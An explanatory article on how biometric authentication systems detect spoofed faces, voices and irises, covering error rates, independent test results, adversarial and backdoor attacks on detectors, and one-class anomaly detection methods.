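# Automated detection of adversarial inputs to authentication systems and its limits

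## How a detector guards an authentication model

Biometric authentication, used by phones, banks and airports, automatically checks a claimed identity against a physical or behavioural trait, such as a face, fingerprint, voice or way of typing. A model called a matcher compares a new input with the data on file for the enrolled person. Because the matcher measures resemblance, it can accept a good enough imitation. Many systems therefore add a detector, a separate test that looks for signs of manipulation and can block an input that the matcher would accept. The detector is usually a trained model too, so it also makes mistakes, and an attacker can study it.

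### The matcher and its threshold

Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe the usual pipeline. At enrolment, a sensor captures the trait and the system stores a description of it under the user's name. At each later attempt, the sensor captures the trait again, a feature extractor turns the capture into a list of numbers (the feature vector), and a matching algorithm compares that vector with the enrolled one. In modern face recognition, the extractor is a neural network trained on millions of images to produce nearby vectors for pictures of the same person and distant vectors for pictures of different people.

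Write f for the extractor, e for the enrolled capture and x for the new one. The similarity score is then

s(x) = sim(f(x), f(e)),

where sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The matcher accepts if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. For ArcFace, a well-known face model, Jain and colleagues give 0.36 as the score above which two pictures count as the same person.

Two captures of one face never give the same vector, because light, pose and age all shift it. Genuine scores therefore vary, as do strangers' scores, and the two ranges overlap. A false rejection occurs when the enrolled person scores below τ, and a false acceptance occurs when somebody else scores above it. Raising τ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and no setting removes both. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *t-EER* that a threshold of minus infinity accepts everyone and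 a threshold of plus infinity rejects everyone. Operators set τ between these extremes in advance, usually based on the false acceptance rate they can tolerate. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, moved to tighten its required false acceptance rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

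A false match rate such as 1 in 10,000 applies to strangers who present their own faces. It does not predict how often the system will accept a stranger who holds up a photograph of the enrolled person, because the photograph scores highly for the same reason the person does.

### Where manipulated inputs enter

The oldest way to attack an authentication system is through its sensor. In a presentation attack, the camera or microphone works normally but records a fake, such as a printed image, a screen, a mask or a played-back recording. Jain and colleagues mention that the Vietnamese security firm Bkav used a 3D mask to get past Apple's Face ID shortly after its release.

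An injection attack skips the sensor and replaces its output with fake data. The international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, assumes the attack happens at the sensor. Kinnunen and colleagues object that this leaves out much of voice authentication. A caller to a bank uses their own phone, so the bank does not control the microphone, and altered audio can enter anywhere between the microphone and the call centre.

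Adversarial examples differ from ordinary fakes in how the attacker makes them. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, define the general problem as finding the smallest change r that makes the model judge x + r differently from x, while x + r remains a valid input. Against a matcher, an impersonator wants s(x + r) > τ while keeping the size of r within a perturbation budget ε, so that the change is hard to notice. Very small changes can be enough. Jain and colleagues report that one generator of perturbed faces cut the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace recognised from 99.82% to 0.17%, at a threshold that lets through 0.1% of strangers. That result concerns hiding an identity, which is easier than acquiring a particular one. An attacker can submit a perturbed image as a file, but sometimes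 the perturbation also works through a real sensor. The same survey cites researchers who turned digital perturbations against a fingerprint detector into working physical fakes.

Attackers can also try to steal the stored templates, which are the feature vectors recorded at enrollment. Encryption is the main protection against this, and a detector of manipulated inputs helps little.

### Where the detector sits

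The simplest arrangement puts the detector before the authentication model. In voice authentication, the detector (or countermeasure) checks that the input is live human speech, and the authentication model (or matcher) then checks whose speech it is. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) treats the detector as a gate that keeps fakes from reaching the matcher. According to *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kanervisto, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2022), developers usually train the two separately, on different data and towards different measures of success.

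A detector can also run beside the matcher on the same input, with the system accepting only if both accept. This gives the same final decision as the gate, and the order affects only speed. Fusion instead uses another classifier to combine the two scores and apply a single threshold to the result, so a very strong match may make up for a doubtful detector score. In another design, the detector reads what the matcher produces, such as its internal values or its scores over many attempts, and so may catch an input that looks ordinary but has an unusual effect on the matcher. ISO/IEC 30107 does not specify where to place the detector.

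### What a detector learns from, and whom it faces

Most detectors are classifiers that learn whatever distinguishes genuine inputs from known fakes in their training data. They do very well on more fakes of the same kinds, and Jain and colleagues list competition accuracies of about 96% for fingerprints and 98% for irises. But in several fingerprint studies they cite, detection accuracy fell below 10% when researchers tested on a spoof material they had left out of the training data. Jain and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors of adversarial perturbations when the perturbations were computed with a new method.

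Developers train an anomaly detector only on genuine inputs, and it flags whatever differs too much from them. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), for instance, models the distribution of genuine iris images and needs no examples of attacks. An attack cannot evade such a one-class classifier just by being unlike known fakes. But the classifier measures only how unusual an input is, so it may flag a genuine user with a scratched lens and miss a fake that looks ordinary enough.

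How well either kind of detector works depends on what the attacker knows and uses. A static attacker designs an input to fool the matcher and ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the input to pass it as well. Even a large, fixed test set of fakes mostly represents static attackers, because nobody designed those fakes to pass the new detector.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In Rosenberg and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input move the output. A grey-box attacker sees only the model's scores, but can estimate gradients by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. A black-box attacker sees only the decision, though many papers use "black-box" for any attacker who lacks the internals, even one who sees the scores. An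 attacker with a complete copy of the matcher is still static if they ignore the detector when computing the attack.

Detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) built voice detectors comparable to strong entries in that year's public competition and defeated them with perturbed inputs under both white-box and black-box access. An attacker without access to the target can also practise on stand-in models of a similar type, an approach that *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) tested.

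### Counting a detector's errors

A detector has two error rates, just as a matcher does, and the testing part of the ISO standard gives them names. APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine. BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine inputs that it flags as attacks. If d(x) is the detector's score for genuineness and τ_d its threshold, then

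APCER = Pr(d(x) < τ_d fails | x is an attack) = Pr(d(x) ≥ τ_d | x is an attack),

BPCER = Pr(d(x) < τ_d | x is genuine).

*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses these definitions and adds the condition that testers choose the threshold on separate development data and freeze it before the test begins.

*Diff-IrisPAD* follows the standard in calculating APCER separately for each type of attack. This is sensible because a detector that stops every print but no masks has an APCER of 0% on prints and 100% on masks, and a pooled figure would depend mainly on the share of masks in the test.

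The equal error rate (EER) summarizes all this in one number, the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, finds that it is the most widely reported measure in its field. The EER is useful for ranking detectors, but few services would choose to operate at that threshold. Testers also find it from the test data, whereas a deployed system's threshold must be set in advance. When Kinnunen and colleagues (2020) set a leading voice detector's threshold using development recordings instead of the test recordings, its detection cost rose from 0.037 to 0.326, on a scale where 1 means the detector is no help. The test contained attacks unlike those in the development set.

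### When attacks are rare

Neither APCER nor BPCER depends on how common attacks are. The meaning of an alarm depends on it heavily.

If a service receives 1,000,000 login attempts and 100 are attacks, a detector with an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1% would catch 95 attacks and miss 5. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine attempts. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real, so someone reviewing them by hand would check about 100 genuine attempts for each attack.

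Reducing the APCER to zero would barely help, since it would add only five real alarms to the 95. Most of the alarms are false because of the BPCER, which would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of them to be real. If attacks were more common, with 10,000 in the million, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

A BPCER of 1% is also optimistic. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial face detectors on 634 volunteers with three models of smartphone. The vendors had configured their products for a BPCER of 1%. The average was 4% in office light with staff guiding the capture, 8% when an app took the picture automatically, and 14% in low light. Here is the same million attempts with those averages, keeping the APCER at 5% (the study measured only errors on genuine users):

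| Condition | BPCER | Genuine users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' target | 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Office light | 4% | 39,996 | 0.24% |
| Automatic capture | 8% | 79,992 | 0.12% |
| Low light | 14% | 139,986 | 0.07% |

A few bad products raise these averages; the medians were 0%, 2% and 4%. Still, only one of the nine products stayed under 3% on every phone in every condition. Another flagged nobody in office light but 66% of users in low light on one of the phones.

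The best current products do better than the worked example. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a US government test of twelve detectors that need no action from the user. One met the required APCER limit, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. At 100 attacks per million attempts, a BPCER of 0.5% would still mean about fifty false alarms for each attack detected.

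Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the first example, the detector raises about 105 false alarms per attack caught, so it is worth running only if a successful attack does more than 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is quite plausible for a bank that only asks the customer to try again, but perhaps not for a service that locks the account. In 2020, Kinnunen and colleagues made the same calculation for voice systems and found that when one attempt in a thousand is an attack, even a strong detector hardly lowers the expected harm. A service that expects no attacks should not run a detector.

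### Why the two error rates do not simply multiply

The figure of 105 assumes that every attack the detector caught would otherwise have succeeded. The matcher would have rejected some of them, so the next step is to calculate how often a fake gets past both.

Suppose that 40% of a collection of fakes score high enough to match, and that 5% of the collection pass the detector. If the two results are independent, 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of the fakes pass both. *t-DCF* (2018), the proposal behind a standard cost measure for voice systems, multiplies the rates in this way, and so do its successors. There are reasonable arguments for doing so. The matcher and the detector do different jobs, and different teams often build them from different features and training data. Multiplying also lets a competition organiser combine a matcher from one laboratory with a detector from another without running both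 on the same recordings. But Kinnunen and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that their main reason is practical, and that some dependence may remain when both systems judge the same input.

The exact share of fakes that get through is the share that pass the detector times the share of those that also match. If the two checks are independent, the second share is still 40%. It could easily be higher, because a carefully made mask may have both a better likeness and more convincing skin. If 80% of the fakes that pass the detector also match, 4% get through. The share could also be lower, if getting the likeness right leaves traces that the detector picks up. The two separate rates establish only that between 0% and 5% of fakes get through.

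An adaptive attacker pushes the joint rate towards 5%. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes the attack as a single optimisation with two goals, to sound like the victim to the matcher and to sound genuine to the detector. It succeeds only if the input clears both thresholds. If every fake that passes the detector also passes the matcher, the joint rate reaches 5%, two and a half times the product of the two rates. This is the maximum only while the detector's error rate holds. Testers measured that error rate on existing fakes, and an attacker who optimises new ones against the detector can raise both the error rate and the maximum.

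Genuine users have to pass both the matcher and the detector. If the matcher falsely rejects 2%, the detector flags 1%, and these errors are independent, the system turns away 2.98% of them.

Testing the complete system avoids the assumption. *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), the plan for a competition in spoofing-aware speaker verification, justifies such testing on the grounds that the matcher behind a strong detector could still be unreliable, even though the best voice detectors reached EERs under 2% on synthetic and converted speech. The 2023 revision of the ISO standard accordingly added a joint measure, which Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* describes as combining accepted fakes with rejected genuine users.

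A joint measure is still an average over the fakes in the test. The whole system's acceptance region, the set of all inputs it would accept as a given user, contains many inputs that no tester has tried, and an adaptive attacker needs to find only one of them.

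## Spotting printed faces, screens and masks

A good print of the enrolled person can pass the matcher, so face PAD looks for traces of paper, glass or silicone, or for signs of a living head that those materials lack. It now makes almost no errors on familiar fakes, but even good detectors can miss a fifth of the attacks or far more when the fakes or the setting are unfamiliar.

### What gives a fake away

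A photograph of a printed face contains marks that a photograph of a live face lacks. The ink forms dots, the paper reproduces fewer colours than skin shows, and photographing the face a second time blurs pores and fine hairs. Early detectors measured such texture with fixed formulas. The local binary pattern, for example, compares each pixel with its neighbours, records which neighbours are brighter, and counts how often each arrangement occurs. A classifier then learns to distinguish skin from paper by these counts. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, reviews these methods and concludes that they work on simple photo attacks but degrade when the lighting or camera changes, or when the attacker has a good mask.

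When a camera photographs a screen, the display's pixel grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor and produce wavy bands called moiré. Glass and glossy paper also reflect a lamp as a hard, flat highlight, while the curved surface of a forehead or nose spreads the light.

A face on a print or a tablet screen is flat. A sensor that times the return of a light pulse can measure depth directly, and some software estimates it from an ordinary image. Depth helps much less against a mask, which is shaped roughly like a face.

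Living skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a mask hides the skin. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) averages the colour of a patch of face in every frame of a video and looks for a rhythm at a plausible pulse rate. The signal is weak and, as Khan notes, poor light and movement disturb it, and the camera often has to record for longer to find it.

In active detection, the system prompts the user to blink or turn their head and checks the response. A printed photo fails this test, and a prerecorded video passes only if it contains the right movement, but someone wearing a flexible mask can turn their head on request. Passive detection analyzes the image or video without prompting the user, which is quicker but gives the detector less information.

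### A network trained on labelled fakes

Most current detectors leave the choice of cue to a neural network. Developers collect recordings of live faces and of fakes, label each one, and adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors on these examples. CASO-PAD, which Khan designed to be small enough for a phone, follows this recipe. For training image i the label y_i is 1 if the face is genuine and 0 if it is an attack, and the network outputs a probability p_i that the face is genuine. Training minimises

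L = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

A genuine face that receives p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that receives p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes change the weights most. The formula doesn't refer to paper or skin, so any feature that separates the genuine training images from the fake ones will lower L.

Khan's own contribution is in the layers that extract those features. An ordinary convolution slides one small grid of weights, the kernel, over the whole image and so looks for the same pattern everywhere. Khan started from MobileNetV3, a standard network for mobile devices, and replaced some of its convolutions with involutions, in which a small sub-network computes a fresh kernel for each position from the content there:

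Y(i, j, c) = Σ H(i, j, g(c), u, v) · X(i + u, j + v, c).

X is the incoming map of features, Y is the outgoing one, and (i, j) is a position. The sum runs over the offsets (u, v) in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. Each channel c, one of the features the network computes at each position, belongs to one of 120 groups g(c), and channels in a group share a kernel H. The rationale for varying H by position is that a highlight or the border of a print occupies a particular place, and a kernel shared by the whole image would treat that place like any other. The network classifies a single 256 × 256 colour frame and has 3.6 million parameters.

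Khan trained and tested it on public datasets, one at a time. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine faces flagged.

| Dataset | Year | People | Attacks | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | Photos and replayed video | 0.00% |
| Replay-Mobile | 2016 | 40 | Prints and screens | 0.00% |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | Two print and two display devices | 0.44% |
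| ROSE-Youtu | 2018 | 20 | Prints, screens, paper masks | 0.82% |
| SiW-Mv2 | 2022 | 600 | 14 types, including silicone masks | 3.11% |

The first four results are close to perfect, but the oldest datasets no longer distinguish good detectors from better ones. On Replay-Attack, seven other methods in Khan's comparison also score 0.00%. On SiW-Mv2, which is more informative, the new layers nearly halved the HTER from unmodified MobileNetV3's 5.93%. It is less clear whether they did so for the intended reason, because the learned kernels Khan inspected on ROSE-Youtu hardly varied from one position to another.

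The SiW-Mv2 figure may also make the detector look slightly better than it is. It is the average of a 2.76% error on attacks and a 3.45% error on genuine faces. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 97%, but the accuracy given in the same results is 95.45%. The error rates and the accuracy were probably measured at different thresholds, with the error rates taken at the one that best suited the test data.

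The network relies on fine detail. On ROSE-Youtu, shrinking the input to 64 × 64 pixels raised the HTER from 0.82% to 7.70%. The kernels it computed for attack images also emphasised sharp detail more than those for genuine faces, and their direction was less consistent. Khan attributes this to printing artefacts and reflections. But fine detail also depends on focus, compression and the camera's sharpening, which vary between phones.

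### Why a single source of data flatters a detector

Dataset builders usually avoid putting the same person in both the training and test recordings, but they often use the same cameras, rooms, printers and screens for both. If a laboratory films its volunteers beside a window and its printed faces under a desk lamp, a network can learn to detect attacks by the lamplight. It would then make no errors on the test but would be useless anywhere else.

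Real datasets are more varied than that, but a network can combine many such weak hints, such as the colour cast of one printer or the compression of one phone. A test drawn from the same recordings cannot reveal this because the hints hold there too, so testers have to change the fakes or the setting.

For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchy nylon masks, each printed with a photograph of a face, and recorded them with an iPhone on people and on mannequins. This gave 51,218 attack images, to which they added 3,760 genuine images of 100 people. They ran five published detectors on these images without retraining the detectors. Each detector came in four versions, each trained on a different three of four public datasets, which included Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU.

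When volunteers wore the mask over the face, average EERs ranged from 1.95% for the best detector to 17.41% for the worst, compared with 4.43% to 28.40% when the mask was on the back of the head and 3.39% to 20.18% when it was on a mannequin. Some detectors therefore generalised well to a type of fake absent from their training data. The worst detector's EER on worn masks had a standard deviation of 20.82 points, larger than its average, so its performance depended heavily on which three datasets it was trained on.

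Even a good detector's error rates can depend heavily on the choice of threshold, which an EER doesn't show. The detector that did best on worn masks had an EER of 6.66% when the mask was on the front of a mannequin. With the threshold set to miss 10% of those mannequin attacks, it flagged 4.82% of genuine images. With the threshold set to miss 5%, it flagged 29.49% on average, again with large differences between training sets. Manasa and colleagues tested only the detectors, so their results don't show how many of these masks a matcher would also accept.

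Adding nylon masks to the training data would help a detector catch those masks, but not the next new kind of fake. Developers train one-class face detectors only on real faces to try to avoid this problem.

### The same masks in a different scene

A new setting can make detection as difficult as a new kind of fake can. Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, recorded live faces and silicone masks through camera glasses of the kind a border officer might wear. The subjects either sat in a car one or two metres away or walked towards the wearer from about six metres, in a corridor or outdoors.

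Each detector received a threshold that let through 1% of the attacks in validation recordings from its training scene, and that threshold stayed fixed for the test. The detector that Ramachandra and colleagues had built themselves gave these averages:

| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks missed | Genuine faces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Car | Walking | 20.52% | 1.99% |
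| Walking | Car | 0.04% | 38.37% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.16% | 24.71% |

It was the best of the seven detectors they compared. When trained on faces in cars and tested on walkers, the other six missed between 22% and 100% of attacks. When trained on walkers and tested on faces in cars, they flagged between 59% and 100% of genuine faces as attacks. These opposite errors suggest that a change of scene shifts most scores up or down together, leaving the fixed threshold in the wrong place.

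They try to prevent such shifts when training their detector. One branch of the network learns to recognise the brightness and blur of a picture, while a penalty pushes the branch that judges fakes to carry no information about either. This helps somewhat. After a move from walkers to cars, the detector flagged 38% of genuine faces with those parts of the training and 58% without them.

Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, however. When tested on walkers, detectors trained on walkers had an average error of 14.93%, worse than the 11.25% for those trained in the car. Blur and distance seem to make that scene hard whatever the training. The study shows that detectors can fail badly when the scene changes, but it gives little evidence of how badly they usually fail, because it used only four masks and each of the three runs tested just one. The 95% confidence interval for the 14.93%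 runs from 1.67% to 55.72%.

### What independent testers found

Researchers in the studies above chose their own test data. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a NIST test in which developers submitted software and never saw the images. The test evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. All the algorithms were passive and used ordinary colour pictures. The test covered nine types of attack, including five used for impersonation, the task that matters for authentication.

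The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation on still images. NIST named and described only the attacks that several developers could detect.

| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Print or tablet, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or tablet, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
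| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No single product achieved all of this, and different companies led on different types of attack. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms had notable ability. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate ones worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, presumably because the four made different mistakes. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still image.

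The two rows for prints and tablets come from the same attacks. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in until the edges of the print and the hands holding it were out of view, errors increased for every algorithm, in some cases sharply. Some of the detectors had evidently relied on signs that somebody was holding up a picture. These signs are real evidence of an attack, but an attacker can easily keep them out of the frame. CASO-PAD could rely on the same signs in the public datasets, since it crops each video frame to its central square rather than to the face.

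The silicone result and the smart-glass study came from different conditions, which may explain why they seem to conflict. NIST's pictures came from a fixed camera, with a cooperative subject near the centre of the frame. Several companies can detect a silicone mask under those conditions, but detecting one on a person walking past is a different task.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested complete products as well as software. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration examined document checks, face matching and PAD in turn. Biometric Update's *Facephi touts exceptional results on RIVTD face liveness detection test* reports that the attacks included printouts, still images on screens, replayed video and paper masks. At least two products caught every attempt. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* describes one,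 a passive system that also met the usability limit on several devices. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes another, which its maker says stopped the attacks in every gender, race and skin-tone group. The same article reports the general finding that both active and passive detection can work, but that false alarms on genuine users needed to come down.

DHS published those results under code names, which Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* points out makes them harder to interpret. The code names also skew what the public hears, because a company with a perfect score has far more reason to reveal its code name than a company with a poor score.

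The follow-up test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, better shows how much systems vary. It covered six active systems and the twelve passive ones mentioned earlier. Only one passive system, from Paravision, met the limit for missed attacks, and Biometric Update judged that only two of the other eleven came close. Eight of the twelve kept false alarms within the required limit, so developers had apparently favoured convenience. Among the active systems, three met the requirement for missed attacks and two met the requirement for false alarms. One active system stopped every attack but failed overall because it flagged about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia, met all the requirements, missing 3.3% of attacks and flagging 4.8% of genuine users, though each check took 23 seconds on average.

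Simple fakes were sometimes harder to catch than elaborate ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from Aware, another vendor, blocked every attack in class C, the class that takes the most specialised equipment. Aware's system missed more attacks overall than the requirement allowed, so it must have let through simpler ones.

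### What passing the ISO test establishes

Vendors often advertise that a product has passed ISO/IEC 30107-3. The current edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is a standard for testing and reporting. It sets rules for measuring APCER and BPCER, but a laboratory, certification scheme or customer sets the pass mark. DHS, for instance, chose the 5% limit itself. A pass therefore means that one version of a product, on particular devices, met a chosen limit against a particular set of fakes. To interpret it, a buyer needs to know the limit, the fakes and the number of attempts.

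NIST's perfect result on silicone masks rests on 207 images. A detector that missed 1.4% of such images would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 207, since 0.986²⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05. This calculation treats the images as independent, but repeated pictures of one mask are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Catching every one of a few hundred attempts with a handful of masks is good evidence that those masks rarely work, but it cannot establish that the miss rate is zero, much less that other masks will fail.

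The standard also does not cover injection attacks, and a pass does not automatically apply to an updated model or an untested phone. The differences between phones in Howard and colleagues' study, described earlier, show how much a change of phone can affect genuine users.

### Attacks on the detector

The fakes in all these tests stood for static attackers. An adaptive attacker who starts with a picture x of a fake would look for a small change r such that

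d(x + r) ≥ τ_d and s(x + r) > τ, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

so that the altered picture passes the detector d and still matches the enrolled person. Khan has published CASO-PAD's code, so an attacker could train a close copy to practise on.

In an injection attack, x + r reaches the detector exactly as computed. An attack through the camera is harder because the attacker must print or display the altered picture, and photographing it adds traces of paper or screen. The attacker has to compute a perturbation that compensates for these traces in advance, and can only estimate the light and angle. The physical fingerprint fakes mentioned earlier show that physical attacks are still possible. Some competitions now ask for detectors that handle both kinds of attack. The *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) used 14 physical and 40 digital variants of attack on each of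 2,875 people.

An attacker can also corrupt the detector before it is deployed. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) assumes an attacker who can replace some of the genuine faces in the training data. The attacker picks one spoof recording as a trigger. A separate network then alters pictures of live people so that they look almost unchanged to a human, but a face recognition model rates them as more similar to the face in the trigger. These pictures keep their "genuine" label, so the detector learns to associate the trigger's features with genuine faces. It later accepts the trigger as genuine but judges other fakes more or less as before.

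Iwamatsu and colleagues tried this on two published detectors. In the most worrying case, with 60% of the genuine images poisoned, the detector accepted the trigger every time, and its average error on ordinary data fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack. The other detector also accepted the trigger every time at a poisoning rate of 50%, but its average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. They describe this as almost no change, though an owner who knew the normal figure would surely investigate. On the OULU-NPU dataset, the trigger was accepted only 43% of the time, even with 80% of the genuine images poisoned.

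Those proportions limit the threat, because an attacker who can replace half of the genuine faces already more or less controls the dataset. A company that records its own volunteers faces little risk of outsiders replacing that much data, but a developer who downloads a repackaged collection from a stranger is more exposed. The success rates also apply only to images of the trigger recording, whereas a real impostor would have to show a fresh spoof to a different camera and still match the victim.

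A developer may also be able to detect the method by running a face matcher over the training set. The altered pictures deceive a human reviewer because the change is in the features that face recognition models measure, so the matcher should show that a large share of the supposedly different volunteers resemble the same person.

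## Anomaly detection and inputs never seen in training

An anomaly detector learns only from genuine inputs, so it avoids the dependence on labelled fakes that limited most of the face detectors in the previous section. But its training data don't show which differences indicate an attack, so a new phone's colour cast and a mask's texture both register only as departures from the faces it was trained on.

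### Drawing a boundary around genuine inputs

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) is a standard anomaly detector. It takes n genuine training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, written as feature vectors, and looks for a compact region that contains most of them. A function φ first maps each vector into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one around the original data. Training then solves

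minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i over w, ρ and the ξ_i,

subject to w · φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin and up against the training inputs, which keeps the region beyond it small. The slack ξ_i is how far training input i falls short of the boundary, and it is zero for inputs on the right side. The constant ν, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily slack is penalized, and at most a share ν of the training inputs can end up outside the region. A developer who chooses ν = 0.05 accepts that up to 5% of the genuine training inputs may fall outside in exchange for a tighter region.

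To judge a new input x, the detector compares it with the training inputs through a kernel, k(x_i, x) = φ(x_i) · φ(x), and passes it as genuine if

Σ α_i k(x_i, x) ≥ ρ.

Training sets the weights α_i, which add up to 1. They are zero for training inputs well inside the boundary, so only those on or outside it affect the decision. A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), which equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. γ sets how fast it falls. The sum is then a weighted average of how close x is to those training inputs. If x is far from all of them, in any direction, the sum is close to 0 and the detector flags it.

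That protection depends on the kernel. With the dot product k(x_i, x) = x_i · x, the boundary is flat in the original space too, and every input on one side of it passes, however far away.

A density method estimates how common each kind of input is among genuine ones and flags those with a low estimate. A Gaussian mixture model, for instance, describes the genuine data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters,

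p(x) = Σ π_j N(x; μ_j, Σ_j),

where cluster j has centre μ_j, spread Σ_j and share π_j of the data. This gives more information than the one-class SVM's single boundary, but it is a harder estimation problem, especially with many features and few recordings.

Reconstruction methods train a network to rebuild genuine inputs and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an attack. *Diff-IrisPAD* trains a network to restore 28,056 genuine iris images after blurring them, adding noise and lowering their resolution. The detector then degrades each new image in the same way, restores it and measures the mismatch. The threshold is the 90th percentile of scores from a separate set of genuine images, so the detector flags about 10% of genuine users by design.

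On 50,612 attack images of eight types, its average of APCER and BPCER was 30.52%. If BPCER stayed near the intended 10%, the detector missed about half of the attacks. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million attempts, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. The likely weakness is that a network good enough to restore a genuine iris can also restore much of a printed one. *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of reconstruction-based face detectors, which may learn what faces look like in general rather than what makes them look live.

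### One-class detectors for faces

In 2017, Arashloo, Kittler and Christmas proposed treating face spoofing detection as anomaly detection, along with a new protocol for testing it. *Learning Generalized Spoof Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2020) describes the underlying assumption that live faces form a closed set, while spoofs are outliers from an open one. Developers can therefore hope to sample live faces well, but not spoofs.

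In *On Effectiveness of Anomaly Detection Approaches against Unseen Presentation Attacks*, Nikisins, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) merged three public datasets of print and screen attacks and tested detectors on types of attack absent from their training data. Detectors trained only on genuine faces generalised better than the usual two-class detectors, which train on both genuine faces and fakes. The advantage did not carry over to harder data. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the Gaussian mixture detector of Nikisins and colleagues had an average error of 43.83% on one set of 3D masks, where guessing would give 50%.

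Newer one-class detectors do much better, largely because their developers found substitutes for the spoof examples missing from training. Huang and colleagues' ssFDANet first separates signs of life from the effects of camera and lighting. It assumes that the face and background in a picture were captured by the same camera in the same room, and that different patches of one live face are equally live. It then alters the features of live faces to imitate those of spoofs, and trains a classifier to distinguish the altered features from the live ones.

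The imitations accounted for most of the reduction in error. When Huang and colleagues trained on one public dataset and tested on another, the separation step alone gave an average error of 34.78%. Using random noise in place of fake features lowered the error only to 33.57%, because a good fake looks very much like a live face and noise is a poor substitute for it. Learned alterations lowered the error to 17.07%, and the complete method lowered it to 5.29%.

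In a second paper, *SLIP*, much the same group (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) instead started from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They wrote captions describing a face partly covered by a photograph or a mask, and used these to train the detector to map covered areas. SLIP is trained without pictures of attacks, but its captions describe what many attacks look like.

They also tested it with each main type of attack held out in turn. The two-class detectors trained on the other types, while SLIP trained only on live faces. With the larger of two training collections, the average errors were as follows:

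| Attack held out | SLIP | Better of two two-class detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3D masks | 17.66% | 34.48% |
| Prints | 25.81% | 38.56% |
| Replayed video | 27.53% | 38.45% |

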